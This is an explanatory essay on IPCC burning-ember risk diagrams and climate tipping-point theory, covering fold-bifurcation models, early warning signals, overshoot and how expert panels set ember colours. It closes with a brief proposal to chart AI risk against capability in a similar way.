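# Burning-ember diagrams and climate tipping points as models for charting the risks of AI

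## Background: how climate assessments chart risk against warming

A burning-ember diagram is a chart of vertical coloured bars that shows how the risks of climate change grow as the world warms. Each bar, or ember, covers one kind of risk, and its colour changes from white at the bottom through yellow and red to purple at the top. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988, published the first of these diagrams in 2001. Other researchers study whether large parts of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, have thresholds, called tipping points, beyond which they reorganise, often abruptly or permanently.

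### What counts as dangerous

Burning-ember diagrams grew out of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in May 1992 and which came into force in March 1994 (IPCC, 2007). Article 2 sets the objective of keeping greenhouse gas concentrations low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system" (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). Governments are to reach that level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain secure and economic development to continue sustainably. Article 2 does not specify a temperature or concentration limit.

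In *Burning Embers*, Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues give three reasons why nobody could simply put a number on "dangerous" warming: model projections are uncertain, impacts differ between regions and sectors, and the meaning of "dangerous" depends on value judgements. More research can narrow the uncertainty in the models and map the regional differences, but it can't settle what people value. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a review in the journal *Climatic Change*, collects examples of dangerous change that imply limits anywhere from 1 to 4°C of warming. The decade 2011–2020 was already about 1.1°C warmer than the second half of the nineteenth century, which means governments have failed if the limit is 1°C but have a good deal of room left if it is 4°C.

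The IPCC responded by charting the risks and leaving governments to judge them. The 2007 assessment team, for instance, drew up seven criteria for choosing reasons for concern but applied only six. It left out the importance of the system at risk, which it considered a matter for policymakers.

### Five reasons for concern

According to Zommers and colleagues, the team that wrote the relevant chapter in 2001 concluded that no single metric was enough to measure the risk. A monetary total leaves out much of the effect on ecosystems and gives little indication of how many people suffer. So the team sorted the risks into broad categories, called the reasons for concern, and gave each its own ember.

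The IPCC groups climate risks into five "reasons for concern", which its *Figure FAQ16.5.1* briefly defines. "Unique and threatened systems" covers ecosystems and human communities that depend on a narrow range of climate conditions, such as coral reefs. "Extreme weather events" covers harm from events such as heatwaves. "Distribution of impacts" covers harm that falls more heavily on some groups than on others, as when a developing country has less capacity to cope with a drought. "Global aggregate impacts" covers worldwide damage added up into one figure, such as the number of species lost. "Large-scale singular events" covers big, abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet.

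The categories of distribution and aggregate impacts overlap on purpose. Gains in one place can cancel losses in another in a global total. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that the 2001 team included the distribution category because such a total does not show who loses.

### Reading an ember

The vertical axis shows the rise in global average surface temperature since 1850–1900, which stands in for the pre-industrial climate. In the current version, the axis runs from 0 to 5°C. A dashed line at 1.09°C marks the average for 2011–2020. The colours show observed impacts below this line and projected impacts above it.

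O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, the chapter of the IPCC's 2022 report that contains the current embers, define the four colours as follows:

- White, undetectable risk: there are no impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change.
- Yellow, moderate risk: scientists can detect impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence.
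- Red, high risk: impacts are severe and widespread, and experts judge them high on at least one of the criteria for a key risk (how large the harm is, how likely, when it comes and how well people or ecosystems can respond).
- Purple, very high risk: the risk of severe impacts is very high, the damage is in significant part irreversible or the hazard persists, and the ability to adapt is limited.

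The step from white to yellow depends on evidence that climate change has caused harm, whereas the later steps depend on severity. White can therefore include real harms that nobody has yet traced to climate change. Tracing them can be hard because researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Crop yields, for example, have risen for decades thanks to fertiliser and better varieties, so a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of climate change has to estimate what yields would have been with the same improvements and no change in climate. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as "severe" is also partly a value judgement, even with explicit criteria.

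For example, the ember for unique and threatened systems begins to turn yellow at 0.4°C, roughly the warming of the 1980s, when researchers first detected impacts on coral reefs, and it is fully yellow by 0.7°C. It turns red between 0.7 and 1.2°C. The evidence for this includes the Great Barrier Reef, where half the coral on shallow reefs in the northern and central two-thirds died in 2015 and 2016. In 2018 the supply of young coral there was 11% of its long-term average. The ember starts turning purple at 1.2°C and is fully purple at 2.0°C, with a midpoint of 1.5°C. An earlier IPCC report projected that reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C. O'Neill and colleagues judge that the proposed technical protections, such as artificial upwelling, are far from ready.

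Each of these ranges is a risk transition, which the chart shows as a gradual change from one colour to the next. A panel of IPCC authors decides where each transition starts and ends through a structured process of private estimates and group discussion. The 2001 report already warned that the temperatures were approximate indicators, not absolute thresholds, so the edge of a colour doesn't mark a line between safety and danger.

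One to four dots beside each transition show the confidence level, from low to very high, which is the IPCC's rating of how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Zommers and colleagues describe experts weighing the length of the blur against the level of confidence, since a narrower range is more useful to policymakers but usually comes with lower confidence. A short blur with one dot can therefore reflect much the same state of knowledge as a long blur with three.

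Here are the upper two transitions for all five embers, with confidence levels in brackets:

| Reason for concern | Moderate to high risk | High to very high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 0.7–1.2°C (very high) | 1.2–2.0°C (high) |
| Extreme weather events | 1.0–1.5°C (high) | 1.8–2.5°C (medium) |
| Distribution of impacts | 1.5–2.0°C (medium) | 2.0–3.5°C (medium) |
| Global aggregate impacts | 1.5–2.5°C (medium) | 2.5–4.5°C (medium) |
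| Large-scale singular events | 1.5–2.5°C (medium) | 2.5–4.0°C (low) |

The values come from the chapter's executive summary, except for the range of 0.7–1.2°C, which comes from the detailed section on unique and threatened systems. The chapter's closing summary differs slightly. It gives an upper end of 4.5°C for singular events and only low confidence for the last step in aggregate impacts, so it would be unwise to rely on differences of half a degree. The broad pattern seems more reliable. Marbaix and colleagues compiled a database of embers from two decades of IPCC reports, including many for particular regions and sectors. When they excluded cases that assume high adaptation, the median risk in reports from the latest assessment cycle rose from moderate at 1.5°C to high at between 2 and 2.3°C.

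An ember's colour doesn't show every increase in risk, which can keep rising within a solid band of red long before it meets the criteria for purple. The chart also has no dates, so it doesn't show whether 2°C of warming might arrive in the 2050s, in the 2080s or in 2100. According to the caption to the IPCC's *Figure TS.4*, the lack of a diagram for a region doesn't imply a lack of risk there. Diagrams were particularly difficult to produce for small islands, Asia, and Central and South America, partly because there were too few detailed local climate projections.

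### Why temperature alone does not fix the risk

*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) gives the IPCC's definition of risk as the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems. The risk from climate impacts comes from hazard, exposure and vulnerability acting together. The hazard is the damaging event or trend, such as a flood. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings or ecosystems in its path, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. A flood over empty land is a hazard but carries very little risk, which is why Reisinger and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to write "flood risk" when they mean only that floods will become more frequent. Risk therefore depends on more than temperature, although a burning-ember diagram, with its column of colours beside a thermometer, suggests that temperature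 determines it.

Hazard, exposure and vulnerability can change over time, and not always together. If people move off a flood plain or build better defences, risk may fall while the floods get worse. Reisinger and colleagues warn that social and economic change can affect even whether risk rises or falls.

In some ember diagrams, the same temperature can have a different colour depending on what is assumed about society. The IPCC's *Figure SPM.4* has three bars for the effects of heat on health, each with a different assumption about how well people adapt. It also has two bars for food security, one for a scenario with effective governance and low population growth, and one for a scenario with slow economic growth and persistent inequality.

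The five embers for the reasons for concern have only one bar each, which assumes low to no adaptation, meaning scattered, local and incremental adjustments to what people already do. Each bar therefore shows how high the risk would be at a given level of warming if people did little to protect themselves. This assumption matters more for some risks than for others. O'Neill and colleagues think that coordinated worldwide adaptation could raise the temperature at which extreme weather becomes a high risk, for example by preventing deaths from heat, but they expect it to help coral reefs much less. The charts also leave out harm from the response to climate change itself, such as bioenergy crops that displace food crops.

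Zommers and colleagues give two practical reasons for keeping temperature on the axis. Researchers could relate much of the literature on impacts to global temperature, and they could relate global temperature to greenhouse gas concentrations, which are what Article 2 is about. Temperature thus connected the harm to what governments had agreed to control. However, the axis doesn't show how fast warming happens. Two degrees of warming over two centuries gives people and ecosystems more time to adapt than two degrees over one, but both appear at the same height on the chart.

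### Where tipping points come in

In the IPCC's usage, a tipping point is a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly and/or irreversibly. A tipping element is a large part of the climate system that may have such a threshold. Candidates include the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north in the Atlantic. Studies typically take tipping elements one at a time and estimate the warming at which each might tip. This produces a set of separate thresholds, whereas a burning-ember diagram shows risk as a smooth change of colour.

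Burning-ember diagrams include tipping points under the fifth reason for concern, "large-scale singular events". O'Neill and colleagues note that these events are sometimes called tipping points, and a single ember covers several tipping elements. It turns yellow between 0.7 and 1.0°C, partly because the ice sheets were by then losing mass much faster. Greenland lost mass more than seven times as fast in 2010–2016 as in 1992–1999. Signs of stress in the Amazon forest and the bleaching of coral reefs are also evidence for placing the transition in this range.

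The panel based the turn to red mainly on how much the sea would rise over the next 2,000 years. In ice-sheet models, the rise is 2.3–3.1 metres if warming peaks at 1.5°C and 2–6 metres if it peaks at 2°C. Risks that take very long to unfold generally count for less in the embers, but the panel made an exception for changes that are very large and can't be undone.

The colour on this ember changes gradually, but that is not evidence against a sharp threshold in a single ice sheet. O'Neill and colleagues report high confidence that Greenland's ice shows threshold behaviour in a warmer climate, but low agreement about the nature of the thresholds. When experts don't know where a threshold lies, the diagram should show it as a range, and a bar that combines several systems with different thresholds will look smoother still.

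### The question for AI

A similar chart for artificial intelligence might replace temperature with capability on the axis. Capability means what an AI system can do, and researchers usually express it as a score on some set of tasks. Temperature is useful as an axis because researchers could link it both to impacts and to greenhouse gases. A capability score would need similar links to harms and to something that developers or governments control. If yellow kept its climate meaning, it would require harm that somebody has observed and traced to AI. Where a person misuses a system, tracing the harm involves estimating uplift, which is how much more that person can achieve with the system than without it. An AI ember would also have to state which safeguards it assumes, meaning measures such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access that reduce the harm a capable system can do. Safeguards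 would play roughly the part that adaptation plays in the climate charts. Purple would require harms that are largely irreversible and hard to adapt to, and it isn't obvious in advance which AI harms those would be, or at what level of capability they would begin.

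## Theory: what a threshold is and why an unknown one looks gradual

In the simplest mathematical model of a tipping point, one number, x, describes the state of some part of the climate system, such as the extent of an ice sheet. A second number, m, describes the driver that acts on it, such as warming. The state changes over time at the rate

dx/dt = m + x − x³

and m changes so slowly that x normally has time to settle. Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, apply this equation to the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon rainforest. They set x = −1 for the present state and x = +1 for the state after tipping, which for Greenland means almost no ice. They admit that this is a strong simplification, but they point out that more detailed models of these systems also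 show two stable states. For the Amazon they leave open whether the forest has a single tipping point at all.

### Two stable states and the jump between them

The term x is a self-reinforcing feedback because it pushes x away from zero, and pushes harder the further x is from zero. The term −x³ pushes x back toward zero, weakly when x is near zero and strongly further out. When m = 0, the two terms cancel at x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. A nudge from −1 to −0.9 makes dx/dt equal to −0.17, so x falls back to −1. A nudge from 0 to 0.1 makes dx/dt positive, and x keeps rising until it reaches 1. So −1 and 1 are stable, and 0 is the unstable boundary between them.

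The same level of a driver can therefore be compatible with two quite different states, depending on the system's history. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) gives the example of the Earth, whose position in the solar system is compatible with both today's warm climate and a deeply frozen "snowball" state.

As m rises, the lower stable state and the watershed move towards each other. At m = 0.3 they are at about −0.79 and −0.34. Every resting state satisfies m = x³ − x, so the two meet where x³ − x reaches its maximum for negative x. This happens where 3x² = 1, at x = −1/√3, or about −0.58, and m = √(4/27), or about 0.385. Above that value of m the lower state no longer exists, and x rises to the only remaining resting state, at about 1.15. Mathematicians call this kind of threshold a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation.

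Lowering m slightly doesn't bring x back, because the upper state still exists at m = 0.38 and even at m = 0. It disappears only at m ≈ −0.385, where x drops from about 0.58 to −1.15. This dependence on the path is called hysteresis. Wunderling and colleagues convert warming into m by multiplying 0.385 by the ratio of the actual warming to the critical warming. On that scale, a system that tips at 4°C would return only once the planet was 4°C colder than before industrialisation. This is not an estimate for a real ice sheet, since it follows from the symmetry of the equation, and the simulations only raise the temperature. But it does illustrate that undoing a change can require reversing far more than the last bit of warming.

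### Slowing down before the threshold

The pull towards the lower state weakens as the system nears the fold, so the system recovers more slowly from small pushes. This is called critical slowing down. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) derives that, for this equation, the displacement after a small push shrinks in proportion to e^(λt), where λ = 1 − 3x². The recovery rate, −λ, is 2 at x = −1 and falls to zero at x = −0.58, where the system no longer recovers.

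Weather pushes real systems about all the time. If each push takes longer to fade, the pushes pile up, so the fluctuations grow (higher variance) and each reading resembles the one before it more closely (higher autocorrelation). *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the formulas for small fluctuations: the variance is −σ²/(2λ), where σ is the strength of the noise, and the autocorrelation between readings a time τ apart is e^(λτ). For the fold model they work out as follows:

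| Driver m | Lower state x | Recovery rate | Variance relative to m = 0 | Autocorrelation, one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Even in this ideal case, most of the signal comes late. At m = 0.3 the driver has covered nearly four-fifths of the distance to the threshold, but the variance has only slightly more than doubled. The tenfold rise comes when only about 1% of the distance is left. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many interacting variables, as real systems have, the usual indicators may appear only very close to the fold.

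Researchers who look for slowing down in climate records can also get false alarms. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a purely linear system, which has no threshold, because the noise is changing. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) argues that researchers must test warning signals on systems that did not tip as well as on systems that did. As an invented example, suppose a signal appears in 90% of systems that are about to tip and in 20% of those that aren't, and that the chance of tipping was 15% to begin with. The signal then raises that chance to only about 44%. Researchers need the 20% figure to calculate this, and they can't get it by studying only systems that tipped.

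### Tipping through noise or speed

A system can also tip without its driver reaching the fold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three mechanisms. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the driver reaches a level at which the stable state disappears, as in the fold model. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations push the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the changing driver moves the stable state faster than the system can follow.

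In the fold model, noise tips the system if it carries x over the watershed. The distance from the lower state to the watershed is 1 at m = 0, 0.45 at m = 0.3, and only 0.11 at m = 0.38. As the driver approaches the threshold, a smaller push is enough to tip the system, so the expected wait for one gets shorter. A noisy system is therefore likely to tip somewhat before the fold, and even someone who knew exactly where the fold is could not predict when the jump will come.

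Rate-induced tipping is less intuitive. One of the examples that Ashwin and colleagues work through is, with the letters changed,

dx/dt = (x + p)² − k

where k is a positive constant and the driver p rises at a steady speed r. If p stands still at any value whatever, there is a stable state at x + p = −√k and a watershed at x + p = +√k. The gap between them never changes, so no level of p is dangerous in itself. Now let p move, and write y for x + p. Then dy/dt = y² − k + r, which has resting points only if r is no greater than k. With k = 1, a driver that moves at speed 0.5 leaves the system lagging a little behind its stable state, but the lag stays constant. At speed 1.1 there is no constant lag to settle into and the system runs away.

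Ashwin and colleagues produce all three kinds of tipping in one simple model of the Earth's average temperature, in which ice reflects sunlight and so reinforces cooling. When they slowly dim the sunlight, the warm state disappears. When they hold the sunlight fixed and add noise, the temperature eventually falls out of the warm state. When they remove the noise and shift the reflectivity settings from one pair of values to another, whether the temperature recovers depends on how fast they make the shift. It wobbles and recovers at a rate setting of 0.18 per year but does not recover at 0.19.

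Neither noise-induced nor rate-induced tipping requires a loss of stability, so they see no reason to expect warnings based on slowing down to work in these cases, although some forms of rate-induced tipping may be predictable by similar methods. If a system is sensitive to the speed of warming, which an ember's axis leaves out, it has no single threshold temperature.

### Why a short overshoot need not tip a slow system

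Suppose m rises to 0.40, just past the fold, and stays there. The lower state no longer exists, but near x = −0.58 the feedback and the brake still almost cancel the driver, so x rises at only 0.015 per unit of time. By the time x reaches 0.58, it is moving about fifty times as fast. If m drops back to 0.3 while x is still at −0.4, x is below the watershed at −0.34 and returns to the lower state. If x has already reached −0.2, it continues to the upper state despite the same drop in m.

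Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, apply this to simple models of four tipping elements. In their AMOC model, they assume a threshold of 4°C and let warming peak above it before settling at 1.5°C. The circulation collapses from 9 to 2 sverdrups (million cubic metres per second) when warming peaks 1°C above the threshold and takes about 3,500 years to settle. It weakens but then recovers when warming peaks 2°C above the threshold and takes only 1,150 years to settle, because the larger overshoot ends sooner.

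For an overshoot that rises and falls symmetrically, along a parabola, the system avoids tipping if

χ < 16 τ² / t²

Here χ is the peak overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the final temperature, τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small push at 1.5°C of warming, and t is the time it spends above the threshold. With a threshold of 4°C and a final temperature of 1.5°C, an overshoot of 1°C gives χ = 0.4, so it is safe if it lasts less than about 6.3 times τ. Halving the time above the threshold allows four times the overshoot. The rule comes from Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, who found the same trade-off when they added noise and held the probability of tipping fixed. The rule holds for shallow overshoots. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*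 (2024) finds that for larger ones the permitted time shrinks faster than the rule predicts.

The time a system can spend above its threshold without tipping varies greatly between systems. In the 2021 models, the AMOC and an ice cap can spend centuries above their thresholds, but the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon can spend only decades or years. The same path of warming can therefore tip one system and not another. A peak of 3.5°C that takes 350 years to come down to 1.5°C destroys the ice cap but not the forest, because the warming never reaches the forest's threshold. A peak of 5°C that comes down in 120 years destroys the forest, but the ice cap survives.

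Treating these figures as a budget for overshooting would be a mistake, because Ritchie and colleagues assume the thresholds instead of estimating them, use very simple models, and leave out the possibility that one tipping element sets off another. The temperature also has to go back below the threshold, and stay there long enough, for the system to recover. Ritchie and colleagues doubt that available technology could cool the planet as fast as some of the safe paths require.

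### From one sharp threshold to a smooth curve

The thresholds of real tipping elements are unknown, unlike the one assumed so far, and this uncertainty alone is enough to make a sharp event look like a gradual curve.

Take a system with one sharp threshold that lies somewhere between 1.4 and 8°C, most plausibly near 4°C. These are the limits and central value of a published range for the AMOC. As an illustration, let the probability density form a triangle that rises from zero at 1.4°C to its peak at 4°C and falls back to zero at 8°C. The chance that the threshold lies below a given temperature T is the area of the triangle to the left of T. Up to the peak, that is

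F(T) = (T − 1.4)² / (6.6 × 2.6)

where 6.6 is the width of the whole triangle and 2.6 the width of its rising side. At 2°C the formula gives 0.36/17.16, or about 2%. At 3°C it gives 15%, and at 4°C 39%. Above the peak the matching formula is 1 − (8 − T)²/26.4, which gives 66% at 5°C and reaches 100% at 8°C.

As warming goes from 2 to 5°C, the system tips at one particular temperature rather than changing gradually. The curve is smooth because people don't know exactly what that temperature is. If someone coloured it yellow up to a 10% chance of tipping, red up to a third and purple above that, the colours would change at about 2.7 and 3.8°C, and the result would look much like an ember. If researchers then narrowed the range to between 3.5 and 4.5°C, all the colour changes would fall within that one degree, although the ice or the ocean itself would not have changed. With perfect knowledge,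 the curve would be a single step at the tipping temperature.

A gradual chart therefore does not show that the underlying process is gradual. Suppose that tipping would do 100 units of damage, so that the expected damage is 2 units at 2°C, 15 at 3°C and 39 at 4°C. Another system might have no threshold and simply do 2, 15 and 39 units of damage at those temperatures. A chart of expected damage would be identical for both. At 3°C, people living with the gradual system would see 15 units of damage and could take it as a warning. With the tipping system, they would have an 85% chance of seeing no damage, assuming the system reacted at once. Evidence about the mechanism is needed to tell whether the chart describes a gradual process or a sharp threshold.

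### What it means to stop just below a threshold

The chance that matters to someone deciding whether to allow more warming is the chance of crossing next, given that the system has not tipped yet. To get it, divide the height of the triangle at T, written f(T), by the probability that the threshold is still ahead:

h(T) = f(T) / (1 − F(T))

This is the hazard rate. On the rising side f(T) is 2(T − 1.4)/17.16, which is 0.070 per degree at 2°C. Dividing by 0.979 gives about 7% per degree. At 3°C, 0.186 divided by 0.851 gives about 22% per degree. These rates apply to small steps, so at 3°C a further tenth of a degree carries a roughly 2% chance of crossing the threshold. Over a whole degree the rate changes, so the chance has to be calculated separately.

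| Warming | Chance that the threshold has been passed | Hazard rate per °C, if not yet crossed | Chance of crossing within the next 1°C, if not yet crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| 3°C | 15% | 22% | 29% |
| 4°C | 39% | 50% | 44% |
| 5°C | 66% | 67% | 56% |

If everyone knew that the threshold was at 4°C, it would make sense to stop at 3.9°C, and warming from 3.0 to 3.1°C would carry no risk of tipping this system. With the triangular distribution, a plan to stop at 3.9°C has a 36% chance of having gone too far. A government can't pick a temperature in the range and know that it is just below the threshold. Every tenth of a degree above 1.4°C carries some risk, and each one is riskier than the last if the system hasn't tipped. Passing the central estimate doesn't by itself make it too late to stop. If the system is still intact at 4°C, halting there avoids a 44% chance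 that the next degree of warming would tip it.

The exact figures depend on using a triangular distribution, especially at the lower end. Wunderling and colleagues draw their thresholds from flat distributions, in which every value in the range is equally likely. A flat distribution from 1.4 to 8°C gives the same 39% at 4°C. At 2°C, however, it gives 9% instead of 2%, and a hazard rate of 17% per degree instead of 7%. Two experts who agree on the range could therefore still differ by a factor of four on the risk at 2°C.

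Reaching a new temperature without tipping rules out every threshold below that temperature. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) treats survival so far as good news for this reason. In the example, the chance that the threshold lies below 4°C falls from 39% at the outset to 29% once people have reached 3°C safely. Even so, the next step in warming is riskier than the previous one was. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) puts a policymaker who learns in this way into a model of the climate and the economy, and finds that the possibility of tipping lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

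### When the threshold may already have been passed

All of this assumes that people would notice at once if the system had tipped, but a slow system can pass its threshold and show little sign of it for a long time. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) therefore separates the moment a catastrophe is triggered from the moment it occurs, and assumes that a planner observes only the second. It uses the term "legacy" for the probability that past warming has already triggered a catastrophe.

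Suppose, for simplicity, that warming jumped to 3°C and stayed there, and that a catastrophe, once triggered, had the same chance of occurring each year, with an average delay of 100 years. With the triangular distribution, the legacy would be 15% immediately after the jump, about 6% after 100 years without a catastrophe, and about 2% after 200. A rapid recent rise therefore leaves a larger legacy than the same rise long ago, and a lack of visible damage just after fast warming is weak evidence of safety.

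Other economic models have no fixed threshold. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) converts experts' tipping probabilities into a yearly hazard that rises in proportion to warming since 2000, with coefficients between about 0.0027 and 0.0046 per degree. At a coefficient of 0.003, holding warming at 2°C above the level of 2000 would mean a 0.6% chance of tipping every year, or about 45% over a century. With a fixed threshold and no delay, the risk would end once warming stopped. The choice of assumption can easily matter more than the exact shape of the distribution.

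The best policy also depends on whether turning back can still help. In the overshoot models, cooling soon enough prevents the collapse. Liski and Salanié assume that a collapse can't be stopped once triggered, but that the damage may depend on conditions when it arrives. They compare the planner to a skater who hears the ice crack and will suffer less harm the closer he is to shore when it breaks. In their model, if retreat reduces the damage a good deal, a large legacy calls for sharp early cuts in emissions, which the planner can relax later if nothing happens. If retreat would reduce the damage only a little, the planner should accept more warming the larger the legacy is, to enjoy the benefits while they last.

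## Expert judgement: how burning embers are made and how they have moved

IPCC authors use expert judgement to set the temperature at which a climate risk becomes high, because it cannot be measured directly. They read the research on impacts, judge how much harm it implies at different levels of warming, and agree on where each colour of an ember should begin and end. An ember can therefore move from one report to the next because the evidence has changed, the authors applied different criteria, or different people made the judgements.

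### The first diagram

Burning embers developed from a simpler "traffic light" diagram from 1990 and 1991, which Mahony and Hulme (2012) describe in *The Colour of Risk*. The diagram changed from green to amber at 1°C above the pre-industrial temperature and from amber to red at 2°C. The researchers who drew it wanted to propose a target, and they advised governments to aim for green and to avoid red in any case.

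Mahony and Hulme interviewed 11 scientists who worked on the embers between 1999 and 2009, and found that an early proposal for the 2001 diagram also ran from green to red. The diagram's authors replaced the green with white because green suggested that some amount of warming was safe, which they did not believe and did not want to imply. They also arranged the five columns in the order they thought looked best, with the yellow rising diagonally from the second column to the fifth, so the slope carries no information about the climate.

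Deciding where the colours should change was harder, because few studies of impacts existed at the time. Zommers and colleagues, some of whom have worked on IPCC embers, report that the 2001 authors mostly thought in broad bands of less than 2°C, 2–3°C, and more than 3°C of warming since 1990. Those authors settled the transitions by consensus at their meetings and revised them in response to reviewers. They didn't follow a systematic procedure or keep a systematic record, so an outsider can't reconstruct why a transition sits at one temperature and not half a degree higher.

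Using 1990 as the zero point also causes some confusion. By then the world had warmed by about 0.6°C since the late nineteenth century, so 2°C on the original axis means about 2.6°C on the current one. When the organisers of a 2009 climate conference added a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial levels to the embers, they had to draw it at about 1.4°C.

In 2004, within three years of the diagram's publication, Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider used its colours as data. They treated the temperatures at which each ember turned red as points on a probability curve for the onset of "dangerous" warming, and calculated that climate policy could cut the chance of such warming from about 45% to almost nothing. Their curve resembles the one for a tipping element with an unknown threshold, but it has a weaker basis because the five embers describe different kinds of harm. The spread between them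 does not measure uncertainty about a single threshold, and a panel that had chosen other categories would have produced a different curve.

### Why the 2007 report had no diagram

For the 2007 report, the IPCC gave the same chapter to nineteen authors, only two of whom had worked on the 2001 version. Some told Mahony and Hulme that they were reluctant to adopt the earlier framework wholesale. The team updated the reasons for concern in words. Late in the process, some of them decided that the diagram needed an update too, and they brought a new version to the plenary, the meeting at which governments approve the summary. Because the chapter itself contained no such figure, government delegations had a procedural ground for objecting.

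Schneider, who led the chapter, later wrote in his autobiography that the main opposition to the diagram came from officials of the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. In the same passage, which Mahony quotes on his blog (Martin, 2014), Schneider adds that some scientists from other countries also found the colours too subjective, while many from Europe, Canada, New Zealand and the small island states wanted the diagram included. The journalist Andy Revkin named the same four governments in a post that Grist excerpted. Schneider was not a neutral witness, and Mahony and Hulme found that, besides government pressure, the drafting timetable was tight and some people in the hierarchy of the IPCC working group on impacts disliked the framework.

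The objecting governments did accept a written version of the same judgements. According to Schneider, this was because words are less powerful than a colourful chart. Words can also be vaguer. An author can write that risks grow with a few degrees of warming, but anyone drawing the chart has to choose the temperature at which a column turns red.

Joel Smith and colleagues, most of whom had helped write the chapter, published the updated embers in a scientific journal in 2009. The diagram based on the 2007 report therefore went through the journal's peer review, but governments never approved it.

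### Key risks, attribution and purple

The 2014 report linked the embers more clearly to particular impacts. The chapter team first placed the transitions on the basis of the literature. Meanwhile, authors from across the working group identified 102 "key risks" in their own fields, meaning risks that could become severe and to which people or ecosystems have limited ability to adapt. The chapter team sorted these into eight groups, matched the groups to the five reasons for concern, and then confirmed or revised each transition. The last step was still a group consensus, as in 2001. Readers could now see which risks the team had considered, but not how it had used them to set the transition temperatures.

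The team also changed the meaning of the colours. In 2001 white stood for impacts that were absent or roughly neutral. Since 2014 the meanings of white and yellow have depended on whether scientists can trace impacts to climate change. The team added purple for very high risk. Red had been the top of the scale in the 2001 and 2009 diagrams, so the purple in the 2014 chart doesn't by itself mean that the authors had become more worried about high levels of warming.

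Confidence ratings for the transitions were introduced at about the same time. Confidence in the first transition was high for unique and threatened systems and for extreme weather, because many more studies had by then traced impacts to climate change. It was only medium for singular events, because it was unclear how quickly the ice sheets would lose mass. *IPCC reasons for concern regarding climate change risks* (O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the 2014 judgements against newer literature and confirmed most of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers were close to the original assessment, so their review gives little indication of whether an unconnected group would have agreed.

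### The 2019 land report, round by round

Critics had long asked for a more formal method. In 2019 IPCC authors tried two, in separate special reports. The report on climate change and land used expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements where data are insufficient.

In the process that Zommers and colleagues describe, the organisers wrote a protocol that fixed in advance who could take part and how they would analyse the answers. Eight of the report's authors, from different chapters, regions and disciplines, formed the panel. The team reviewed more than 300 journal articles and put the evidence from each into a shared database. The experts then agreed on partly numerical criteria for each level of risk. For example, a risk was moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people or to affect between 50 and 300 million hectares.

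Choosing numbers like these still requires a value judgement, since science can't establish that a million people is the right place for a line. But stating the numbers lets everyone see that judgement. If two experts disagree about when an ember should turn red, they can work out whether they read the studies differently or have different ideas of what counts as severe.

The elicitation itself had three rounds:

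1. Each expert privately gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the warming at each transition of each ember, with reasons. The organisers removed the names, combined the answers into a probability curve for each transition, and showed the curves to the whole panel.
2. The experts could revise their answers. This usually meant going back to the literature on transitions where their own estimate differed from the others. The organisers again removed the names and shared the results.
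3. A facilitator led a group discussion. One expert presented an ember and cited the studies behind each choice, and the panel discussed every transition until it agreed.

The design borrows from two older methods. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator guides a small group to a single probability distribution. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or self-assured colleague to sway the others, while discussion lets experts discover that they have been using a word in different ways. Experts on the land panel had done this with "adaptation", and their range for the transition to very high risk narrowed once they had agreed on what counted as adaptation and what counted as a limit to it.

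For the ember on the stability of the food supply, the curves for the first transition (undetectable to moderate risk) and the last (high to very high) narrowed between the first and second rounds, as the experts read each other's evidence and reasons. The curve for the transition from moderate to high hardly changed. The panel still had to settle on one range for it in the third round. The finished ember shows that range in the same style as the other two, so a reader can't tell from the colours that the experts' private estimates still differed.

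This is awkward because people tend to use the transition to red. Mastrandrea and Schneider, for example, took it to mark the onset of danger. Some critics want the IPCC to publish the full range of individual judgements and any disagreements, which in this case would have given policymakers information that the ember leaves out.

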